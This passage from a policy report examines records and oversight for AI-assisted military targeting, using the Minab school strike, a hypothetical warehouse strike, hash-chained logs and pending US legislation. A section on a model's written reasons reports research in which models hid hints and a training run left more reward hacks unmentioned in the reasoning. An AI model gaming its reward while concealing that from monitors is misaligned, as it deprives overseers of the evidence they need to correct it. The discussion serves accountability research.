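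An analyst reportedly spotted signs of a school in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. This account comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of an unreleased internal Pentagon review published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Bloomberg reported on the review in September. The Decoder, relying on the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and unconnected databases.

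Officers may have had another chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, commanders seeking "expediency" ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. If so, the software worked as a safeguard and people overrode it. Haste is a weak excuse because, as Human Rights Watch argues, a military cannot justify skipping precautions by citing time pressure that it created by choosing an AI-enabled method.

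Bloomberg's sources described a different failure. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Both accounts could be true, since a platform can warn that an entry is overdue for review without detecting that newer images contradict it. Stricter rules would address commanders dismissing alerts, but a missing alert requires better software. To choose between these remedies, an investigator would need a log of which alerts appeared, on whose screen, and what that person did next.

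According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A reviewer might have missed the school too, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

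Nobody has publicly established that an AI system nominated the school or mistook it for a military building. In March, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to officials who spoke to the New York Times, as reported by Futurism. Those officials called the bombing "human error" whatever the inquiry might find. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who also blamed humans.

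Bloomberg's September report is the strongest published evidence that AI played some part in the strike. Officials involved in the internal review listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike goes well beyond this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

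The claim of overreliance is mainly about how people used the software. Maven reportedly cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff trusted it to catch what they no longer had time to check. This could happen even if every part of the software worked as designed.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school in Minab is too narrow. According to the paper, AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. This is plausible for Minab, because an old database entry is less dangerous when analysts have days to check it. It is also difficult to disprove, since almost any mistake in a fast campaign would fit. A fair test would compare how often analysts caught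 outdated entries before and after Maven was introduced, but the files needed for this are secret.

### The inquiries and Congress's requests

Military analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. Within a week, they had completed the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, and the results indicated that the United States was probably responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

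Instead, the Pentagon opened a separate formal investigation in March, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at the time. A US official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together, which one of CNN's sources disputed. The official said the case called for investigators who had no part in the strike. This position has some merit because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data.

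The investigators came from outside Central Command but submitted their findings to it in April. CNN's sources said that the command then "locked down" the interview material and let only a handful of officers see it, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The official attributed the delay to the need for further examination, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. That may be true, but the delay left the command that had carried out the strike in control of who could read about it.

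Members of Congress mostly had to ask the administration for information. In a letter that mentioned the Minab strike, more than 120 Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the military was limiting civilian casualties and what role AI had in selecting targets. By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. On July 13, lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

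It is mostly unclear what Congress received in return. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which falls short of admitting responsibility. Senators introduced several bills on military AI, and witnesses told a congressional hearing on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing put the general problem on the public record, but such testimony cannot replace the file on a particular strike. Some members may have seen more in classified briefings.

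The investigation was still unpublished on September 22, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes further Bloomberg reporting. Officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and civilian protection.

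Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for publication of the investigators' findings. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. It also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. This is evidence that an agency can correct faults without giving outsiders access. But outsiders cannot compare the changes with the causes the investigators found, and Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's official databases.

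### How the cases bear on the argument for access

Of the five premises behind the argument for access, the Minab strike most clearly supports the premise that an agency should not be the only judge of its own errors. The military had good evidence of its responsibility within a week, but the findings were still secret almost seven months after the strike. This supports outside access whether or not AI had any part in the bombing, so it is as much an argument about military investigations in general as about AI.

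Central Command accepted that the Iraq strike had killed a civilian by mistake, but could not say whether software had helped choose the target. This supports the premise that correcting faults requires someone to reconstruct what happened. If the information was never stored, access alone would not have solved the problem.

The Minab strike also shows why summaries are a poor substitute for records. Anonymous officials described it to different reporters, whose outlets ran headlines blaming humans in March and AI in September. Leaks are not official briefings, and the investigators may have learned more between those months. Still, a legislator who had only these accounts could not tell whether the main fault was in the database, the software or the command.

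Minab provides strong evidence that officers under time pressure miss outdated database entries. The evidence that they miss errors in AI recommendations is much weaker, because nobody has shown that there was a bad recommendation for an officer to reject. The reports about Lavender would directly support the claim that officers miss such errors, since a 20-second check could hardly detect most mistakes, but the Israeli military disputes the reports, and the files that could settle the dispute are closed.

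Neither case can show how much recommendations change officers' decisions. Even a published rejection rate would not be enough, because if officers approved 98 percent of Maven's proposals, they might be rubber-stamping them, or the proposals might be good. A reviewer would have to sample the approved targets, examine the original intelligence without seeing the software's recommendation, and count how many still looked like lawful targets.

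## What a recommendation record has to contain

Reviewers can check a sample of approved targets only if someone kept a file on each recommendation. This file, the recommendation record, covers the software's inputs and outputs, what the approving officer saw and decided, and what happened afterward. An overseer who asks for "the record" may instead receive a system log, an explanation or a decision memo.

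A system log is a list of events, such as a user signing in or a query running, that software records automatically in order of time. It is usually detailed, but the events behind one recommendation may be scattered among thousands of others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that files each action of an AI agent (a program that carries out long series of steps) under fixed headings. In a simulated investigation of how safety rules had been applied, every result from the structured records was relevant, compared with 1.3 percent of the results from a plain text search.

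An explanation is an account of why the software produced its output. The 2025 white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, by the German defense company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the example of software that cannot decide whether a boat is military or civilian. A heat map of the image explains the result by showing that the boat's harpoon wrongly pushed it toward "military". The map exposes the fault, but it does not show whether anyone looked at the map before acting.

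A decision memo gives a person's reasons, is often written afterwards for superiors or lawyers, and contains only what its author chose to include. A recommendation record can contain a memo, an explanation and extracts from the log, but it ties them to one recommendation and preserves them as they were at the time. The system's manual and settings cannot replace the record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration shows only what a system could do, so a record of its operation is needed to establish what it did.

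### A warehouse on a target list

In a hypothetical war, an analyst asks a decision-support system for sites that supply enemy artillery in one district. The system scores 40 buildings and displays the top five. It ranks a warehouse first based on two satellite images. One, taken the previous August, shows soldiers unloading ammunition. The other, taken three days ago, shows trucks at the loading dock. But an aid organization rented the building in February to store flour, and the trucks were delivering it.

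The officer approves a night strike, which kills four workers. The record below would let a reviewer work out why.

| Field | Entry for the warehouse | Question it helps answer | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Ranking model 4.2, installed May 2 | Which other targets came from the same software? | How far the fault may have spread |
| Settings and prompt | "Sites supplying artillery"; no age limit on images | Did the request let old images in? | Whether to change the request or the model |
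| Data sources with dates | Images from May 11 and the previous August | How current was the evidence? | Whether the software misread a new image or relied on an old one |
| Ranked alternatives | Fuel depot second, at 84 percent, with recent sources only | Was a better-supported target available? | What the officer could have chosen instead |
| Confidence | 87 percent that the building holds ammunition | How certain did the software appear? | Whether high scores are more reliable than low ones |
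| Civilian-harm estimate | One death at night, assuming a military store | What harm did the officer expect? | Whether the estimate was wrong or the officer disregarded it |
| Warnings shown | Small icon: "source older than 180 days" | Did the software detect the old image? | Whether to add a warning or redesign one |
| What the officer saw, and for how long | Summary page, 50 seconds; icon never opened | Did the warning's text reach the officer's screen? | Whether the officer dismissed the text or never saw it |
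| Edits | Analyst moved the strike from 14:00 to 02:00 | Who changed the proposal? | Whether a person or the software chose the hour |
| Decision | Named officer approved the 02:00 version at 21:40 | Who approved exactly what? | Who answers for the final version |
| Outcome | Four dead; no secondary explosions | Was the recommendation right? | Whether the software's errors form a pattern |

The fields are most useful in combination. The August image led the software to treat the building as a military store, which produced the low estimate of civilian harm. The software flagged the image's age, but the officer had to click an icon to read the warning. Without the image dates, the file would make it look as if the model had mistaken flour trucks for military ones. The agency might then retrain the model and leave the outdated entry in its database.

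For each data source, the record needs at least two dates: when the image was taken and when someone last checked the conclusion drawn from it. A database entry can have a recent "last updated" date because a clerk corrected its spelling, even if nobody has looked at the building for years. The record also needs to state what each confidence figure refers to, since an 87 percent chance that a building holds ammunition is different from an 87 percent chance that it is a lawful target.

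The system should store an image of the screen as well as the data behind it, to preserve what the officer saw. In a mock-up of a submarine display in the white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, a low-confidence warning covers part of the main screen, where it is hard to miss. A stored list of warnings would not distinguish that display from the small icon in the warehouse case. Viewing time is only an upper limit on how long the officer spent reading, since the officer may have been on the telephone for 40 of the 50 seconds. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot show what an approver understood.

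The decision field should identify the exact proposal that the officer approved. Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. A user clicks to confirm a message in a chat window, and the firm's AI agent sends it to a press address. The email still breaks the firm's written policy, because the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. Likewise, if the analyst had switched to a larger bomb after 21:40, the officer's approval should no longer have counted.

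Existing designs cover only part of the table. The eight headings that Bindschaedler and colleagues use include the software version, the sources consulted and the prompt shown to the approver. They do not cover a civilian-harm estimate, the ranked alternatives or viewing time, so a ministry that adopted a general-purpose recorder would have to add the fields specific to targeting.

### A tamper-evident log in three entries

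An agency might be tempted to change its records after a bad strike. A tamper-evident log cannot prevent this, but it lets others detect the change. The log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

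In the design described by *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software calculates each entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content. The warehouse log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters (real ones often have 64):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software ranks the warehouse first | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Officer views the summary for 50 seconds and approves | 7c1e | b920 |
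| 3 | Damage assessment reports four dead | b920 | 4fd3 |

To check the log, an inspector recalculates every hash, starting with the first entry. Suppose someone has changed "50 seconds" to "10 minutes" in entry 2. The calculation now gives 18aa instead of the stored b920, so the inspector notices. A more careful forger would also replace b920 with 18aa in entry 2, but entry 3 would still list b920 as the previous hash, and the two entries would no longer match. The forger would then have to correct entry 3 as well, which would change that entry's hash from 4fd3 to, say, e65d.

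The chain is consistent again, so nothing inside it reveals the forgery. Only someone who received the original final hash, 4fd3, before the change can tell that the log is different. Detecting the deletion of entry 3 would also require that outside copy, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that a log run by the operator alone still requires outsiders to trust the operator. An inspector general could collect the latest hash every evening. This would require much less access than reading the log, since the hash does not disclose the target.

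The technique takes little time or storage. In tests on simulated workloads, the full system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. Storing the images and video behind each recommendation would take far more space.

Even with an outside copy, the chain proves only that the entries have not changed since someone deposited the hash, not that they were true. If the software wrongly recorded the warehouse as a military store, the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

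Testing whether a record is complete requires a second record from a different source. Checking Admiral Cooper's statement that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot would require one too, but by Zhao's standard the statement is too vague to audit. Someone would first have to specify the rule, the strikes and dates it covers, which records would settle the matter, who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. A checkable version might be that an authorized officer approved the target, weapon and time in advance for every bomb US aircraft dropped in March on a target nominated by software.

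To test the claim that every weapon release was approved, an inspector could compare the headquarters' approvals with the aircraft's weapon-release data. One release without an approval would contradict the claim, provided the approval log was complete for the period. Supporting the claim would require a matching approval for every release. If a relevant log was lost, the inspector might have to leave the question undecided. Central Command was in a similar position when reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the 2024 strike in Iraq.

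Agencies will also want to delete old files, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that careless deletion can make the remaining chain impossible to verify. *aiAuthZ* solves this by erasing the sensitive content, keeping the hashes and decisions, and logging the erasure as a new entry. An overseer could then confirm that an officer had approved the warehouse, but could no longer inspect the images.

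### Intact logs and legal findings

Even if the warehouse log is complete and unaltered, it may be inadequate for a court or an inspector who has to make a legal finding. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test of evidentiary adequacy, meaning whether a record can be used to answer a particular yes-or-no question about specific events. The record must connect the events to the relevant legal category, which Janssen calls typing, and show the relation between them on which the answer depends.

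One of Janssen's questions is whether a human was able to intervene. The warehouse log shows an approval at 21:40 and an explosion more than four hours later, at 02:00, but these times don't establish whether the officer could have stopped the strike in between. The officer may have gone off duty at 22:00, or only a higher headquarters may have had the power to recall the aircraft. To answer the question, the record must show who had authority to stop the strike at each point and how late an order could still have reached the pilot.

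In another of Janssen's examples, information should not pass between two parts of a company. One AI agent reads confidential files about a deal, and another sends a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, so a list of permitted actions cannot show whether confidential information passed from the first agent to the second. In the warehouse case, the question is instead whether information arrived where it should have. The aid organization may have reported its lease to a liaison office in February, and the targeting system may have queried its database in May. The logs could record both events without showing whether the report had reached that database. The analyst's note about the Minab school, reportedly stored in an unconnected system, is a real example.

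Janssen's argument is partly true by definition, since it assumes a log without categories or relations and then shows that the log lacks the information needed to answer questions about them. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the records in use already contained this information. The report proposes an experiment to test the criterion's practical value but gives no results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one from a bare log, one from a log that also traces where data came from, and one from a record with both relations and legal categories.

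The criterion covers only findings of fact, so it presumably would not settle whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive in relation to the military advantage, which is a matter of judgment. A record can also meet the criterion and still be false. Legal categories are especially risky because if the targeting staff enter only "military objective" beside the warehouse, the record contains their conclusion instead of the evidence. The label is useful only if the file also shows who applied it and on what basis. Still, the argument supports a sensible order of work, in which designers write down the questions an investigator will have to answer and then choose the fields.

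### How recording changes conduct

People may behave differently once they know that a system is recording them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the ways an organization rearranges its work to produce the records that oversight demands, and for the effects of doing so. The idea builds on Philip Agre's 1993 argument that someone has to divide an activity into units a computer can register before the computer can track it, and that people then adjust their work to those units.

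For example, some employers used badge swipes to check office attendance, and some employees responded by swiping in and leaving soon afterwards. Amazon reportedly reacted by requiring visits of at least two hours. Similarly, if an agency flagged every approval made in under a minute, its officers might start leaving the screen open for just over a minute.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed professionals to see whether such effects occur with AI and other algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through an online platform and screened them for work with algorithms, until 100 had completed the full survey. The respondents came from 21 countries. They answered multiple-choice questions about their organizations' records and could add written comments, which the researchers grouped by theme.

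Fifty-eight respondents agreed that keeping records had changed their organization, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behavior, often by becoming more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and reversed them after the audit. A tamper-evident log would have preserved both the changes and their reversal, but it would do nothing about an officer who just waits for the time to pass.

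These figures are evidence that evasion happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in an army. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, most with no more than five years' experience, describing colleagues in commerce, finance and similar fields. Soldiers work under stricter discipline, which may make open resistance rarer, but they may also have more to fear from the file.

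Almost half of the respondents (47 percent) said that their organizations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. If commanders used viewing times to rank their officers, the times would soon become a worse measure of how carefully officers studied a target. It would help to collect several signs of attention, such as whether the officer opened the sources or asked for another image, and to keep them out of routine personnel assessments. This would not remove the problem, because officers can also learn to open sources just to appear attentive.

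### The reasons a model writes

A system built on a language model can also produce written reasons for its recommendation, which are easy to read but may not reflect what the recommendation depended on. For the warehouse, the model might write that recent truck traffic indicates an active ammunition store, although its ranking depended mostly on the August image.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research on this problem. In several experiments, researchers placed a hint in a question, and language models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Another study found that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But there is also evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A long written calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model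 reached its answer than a paragraph that justifies a score.

Training can make written reasons less reliable. In October 2026, Google published an analysis of a small training run that had put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

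If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the omissions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a military system would omit its real reasons. They do show that pressure on what a model writes can remove the evidence of a fault without correcting the fault. A contractor that trained its software to give reasons that military lawyers found acceptable might run into the same problem.

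The written reasons still belong in the record if the officer read them, because they may have influenced the decision. To find out what influenced the software, a reviewer can run the same version again with the same settings and remove one source at a time. If the warehouse's score falls from 87 to 30 percent without the August image, that image affected the score, whatever reasons the model gave. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the reviewer would need to repeat the test. The test also requires the original model and inputs, which the ministry may not control.

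### Logs in a contractor's hands

A private company may supply the model, run the servers and keep the logs. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe the resulting "audit asymmetry", in which a military that can see a model's behavior only through the supplier's documents and interface may be unable to reconstruct why the model changed or withheld an answer. They also warn of "version drift", in which a supplier's updates change the recommendations or the kinds of errors they contain. If the supplier replaced the warehouse model in June, a reviewer who reran the request in July would be testing different software.

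Contracts can also limit what the record contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues left models' raw reasoning out of their recorder partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Maven runs language models from several companies, so it could be subject to different terms from each company.

Wei and Shu propose that the state own the layer of software between the models and the people who use them. Every request and answer would pass through this layer, which would log the model and version, the prompt, any rules that applied, what the humans did and what followed. Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own framework, so it offers no evidence that this works. But the basic idea is sound, because a ministry can record whatever crosses its own systems without the supplier's help.

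Such a layer would miss anything that happens on the supplier's side, including hidden instructions added to a prompt or a filter that removes part of an answer. To cover these, the ministry would need contract terms that require the supplier to identify each version, announce changes, keep old versions available for testing and hand over its logs on request. An overseer would also need a right to that material, because otherwise the ministry could truthfully reply that it did not have it.

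The advantage of the supplier's logs is that the ministry doesn't write them. If the supplier logged 9,000 requests in a week and the ministry recorded 8,200, an inspector knows to look for the other 800. The supplier has its own reasons to hide faults in its product, so its logs are better used as a check on the ministry's records than as a replacement for them.

### Recommendations that were rejected or never shown

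A recommendation can be stopped at several points before it leads to a strike. In the warehouse case, the officer might have refused the strike, the analyst might have dropped the building from the list, or the software might have ranked it sixth and displayed only the top five. An investigation that starts from a strike will normally miss all of these cases, because none of them ends in one.

Rejections are easier to record, because a person or a rule acted on a visible proposal. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores the proposed action with the verdict of any rule that checked it, including a refusal. For mission recommendations, the record should also give the reason for the refusal, at least by selecting from a short list such as weak evidence, too much risk to civilians, or no aircraft available. An officer who turned down the warehouse because the image was old found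 a fault in the system, whereas one who turned it down for lack of aircraft did not. Without the reason, a reviewer would count both refusals as evidence of careful scrutiny.

Candidates that the software scored but never displayed are harder to record. A recorder that starts when a model proposes an action will miss them, but they can reveal errors that no officer had a chance to catch. If the real ammunition store was ranked sixth and never displayed, the software made two mistakes. It recommended the wrong site, and it ranked the right one too low for an officer to see. The approved recommendation shows only the first mistake.

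Keeping a full record of every candidate may be impractical, and it can be harmful, because a system like Lavender would leave a permanent file of suspicions about huge numbers of people whom nobody meant to target. The ministry could instead keep the cutoff, the number of candidates above and below it, and complete records for a random selection of those below. It could also preserve the model and its input data for a fixed period, so that a reviewer could regenerate the full list when an investigation required it. The record also needs to show each change to the cutoff, who made it and when, because lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70 could add thousands of people to a target list without any change to the software.

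## Legal duties to create, keep and report the records

A right to see records does little for overseers if nobody had to create them, or if the agency could delete them before anyone asked. Missing records may explain why Central Command could not say whether AI had contributed to the 2024 strike in Iraq. Overseers therefore depend on rules about what an agency must record, how long it must keep the records, and which events it must report without being asked.

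The Federal Records Act already requires the head of each US federal agency to make and preserve adequate documentation of the agency's decisions, and agencies need National Archives approval to destroy records. An officer's signed approval of a strike is plainly a record under the act. It is much less clear that the act covers records of the 35 buildings that the software scored but never displayed in the warehouse example. An agency that kept only the signed approval could argue that it had documented the decision adequately.

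### What the Senate bills would record

In 2026, senators introduced several bills that would go further. The table covers the five that set rules for AI in the use of force, based on Just Security's section-by-section comparison.

| Sponsor and bill | What someone would have to record | Who would keep or receive it | Delay, exemption or waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Records relating to targeting decisions | The department would retain them | None mentioned |
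| Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI | Congress would get notice of certain capabilities | Notice could wait if immediate disclosure might endanger national security |
| Schiff, Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Incidents and system failures, plus a named commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Repositories for incidents and failures | None mentioned |
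| Coons and Reed, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Some combination of monitoring, incident reports and logs | Congress would get notice of exempted systems and could object | Some categories exempt, including weapons the Secretary of Defense finds safer and more reliable than the alternatives |
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | No general duty | No general duty | The Secretary could waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances |

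Kelly's bill comes closest to requiring a recommendation record, because its duty begins with the targeting decision. Schiff's repositories would contain only cases that someone had already recognized as failures. But Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions, which in the warehouse case would show whether a person or the software had moved the strike to 02:00.

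Gillibrand's audit duty depends on which uses count as "high-consequence". A target-ranking tool should qualify, but a ministry might argue that a program that only translates intercepted calls does not, even if a mistranslation put someone on a target list. The bill would also send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, and those referrals could give an overseer a list of doubtful recommendations. The provision for delayed notice has a reasonable purpose, because announcing a new capability during an operation could expose it, but a delay with no firm end date could become an exemption.

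Coons and Reed would let Congress object to an exemption before it took effect, not just receive notice of it. To use that power well, members would need evidence about whether the weapon was safer than its alternatives. The Secretary would make that finding, so Congress would rely on the department's own test results unless someone else could check them.

Slotkin's bill relies on three prohibitions, which cover nuclear launch decisions, certain surveillance of people in the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. It has no general record-keeping scheme, but to waive the prohibition for an autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to show that the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators doing similar work. The Secretary would therefore also need data on the operators' errors, which armies seldom collect in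 a form that allows a fair comparison. Software that recommends targets to an officer would not need a waiver, so the bill would not require this evidence for it.

A sixth bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act from Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the department to study how AI affects the skills and performance of its personnel. The study could show how common automation bias is in real units, but would not help anyone reconstruct a particular strike.

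Just Security's comparison gives no retention period for any of the bills. If the final law also lacks one, that would be a serious omission, because a duty to "retain" targeting records could mean thirty days or thirty years. The agency would probably choose the period itself, and it would have reason to choose a short one to limit storage costs and avoid embarrassment.

### The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027

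Few defense bills become law on their own, so their sponsors usually try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the main defense policy law that Congress passes every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee approved its version a week later by 18 votes to 9, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his measure, citing its cost and the administration's conduct in going to war with Iran. The vote therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much support the AI rules have.

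The main Senate provision, section 1647, covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it would reach software that the current Directive 3000.09 leaves out. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text largely tracks the bill by Coons and Reed and borrows substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft, perhaps partly because it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

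Under the committee's framework, systems would have to maintain records of target selection data and logic. "Data" would clearly cover the two satellite images in the warehouse case, but "logic" is harder to apply to a model that learned its patterns from examples. A contractor might satisfy the requirement by storing the model's written reasons, which can be unreliable, unless regulations also required the department to keep the model version and inputs.

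Section 1647 would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", defined partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This would give departments an indirect reason to keep records. To prove compliance, a department would need to show who could have stopped a strike and until when, which the warehouse log did not record.

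The incident repository in the Senate text would hold data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are the most useful addition because they could include recommendations that never led to a strike. If the officer had refused to bomb the warehouse because the image was old, that refusal might count as a near miss, and reporting it might alert other units that use the same software. But somebody would have to report it, and a busy officer may consider the refusal routine.

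The committee assigned the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can reject the cut, but if it doesn't, the office would have to take on this additional work with much less money.

Section 1653 would direct the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Just Security does not describe any record-keeping duty in the section, but it would still help an investigator determine which of the people named in a record was answerable.

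The House bill has two provisions from Representative Sara Jacobs. Section 1502 would set up a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI systems. Section 1524 would order a revision of Directive 3000.09 and has the widest scope of any provision described here, covering AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a list that includes operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. Section 1524 would cover nearly every step in the warehouse strike.

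The two chambers' approaches would treat that strike quite differently:

| Provision | Would it cover the ranking software? | What an investigator could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647, records | Yes, as AI used in targeting | The images and some account of the ranking |
| Senate 1647, repository | Yes, but only after an incident | An entry if someone classed the strike as a failure, unintended behavior or a near miss |
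| Senate 1653 | Only through rules on the chain of command | The person answerable for the strike |
| House 1502 | Yes, but only after an incident | A report if someone identified a fault or vulnerability in the software |
| House 1524 | Yes, by name | Whatever the revised directive required under "auditability" and "traceability" |

The repository might not record the warehouse case or the Minab strike. In the warehouse case, the software flagged the old image as designed, but an officer did not open the warning, so a unit could truthfully report that the system had worked. In the Minab strike, commanders reportedly ignored alerts that the platform did show. A repository limited to technical faults would miss both cases. To include them, its rules would also have to cover strikes in which people overlooked or dismissed a correct warning.

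The Senate approach would put more of the duties into the statute, while House section 1524 would leave more to the Pentagon. Combining the House's broad scope with the Senate's explicit duty to keep the data would be better than either approach alone. As Just Security describes them, none of the four provisions would give an external overseer a right to read an individual recommendation record. They would mainly make it more likely that a record existed when someone with that right asked for it.

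### The compromise text of December 2026

By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's position was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust AI safeguards in the final act.

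The compromise text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated December 8, 2026, was a draft without a bill number. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it became law. According to Just Security, votes were expected in December or January, and vetoes are relatively uncommon.

It is unconfirmed which of the four AI provisions survived. The draft's first two titles deal with procurement and with research and testing, and their section headings include a "test and evaluation repository" but no duty to record targeting recommendations. This absence proves little, because the House and Senate provisions were numbered in the 1500s and 1600s, which belong to much later titles. Negotiators also merge and renumber sections, so searching the final act for phrases such as "incident repository", "target selection" and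 "materially influence" is more reliable than searching for the old numbers. Until the final act is checked, the provisions are best treated as proposals.

In July, Just Security predicted that Congress would very likely enact at least some safeguards on human judgment, training, monitoring or accountability. An act that required better training and banned AI from nuclear launch decisions would fulfill that prediction without improving the records, and the warehouse log would contain no more detail than before.

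### National security directives since 2024

An administration can set rules for its own agencies much faster than Congress can, but the next administration can withdraw them just as quickly. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. A companion framework required agencies to compile an annual inventory of their high-impact uses of AI. The inventory helps an overseer learn which systems exist and which records to ask for, although it does not show what a system recommended.

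President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the earlier document outdated and argues that it burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. The Biden rules had lasted less than two years. A statutory duty would be harder to remove, which is a good reason to want one even if the current directive were perfect.

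The new memorandum does not require agencies to log AI recommendations. It does contain several provisions that affect records:

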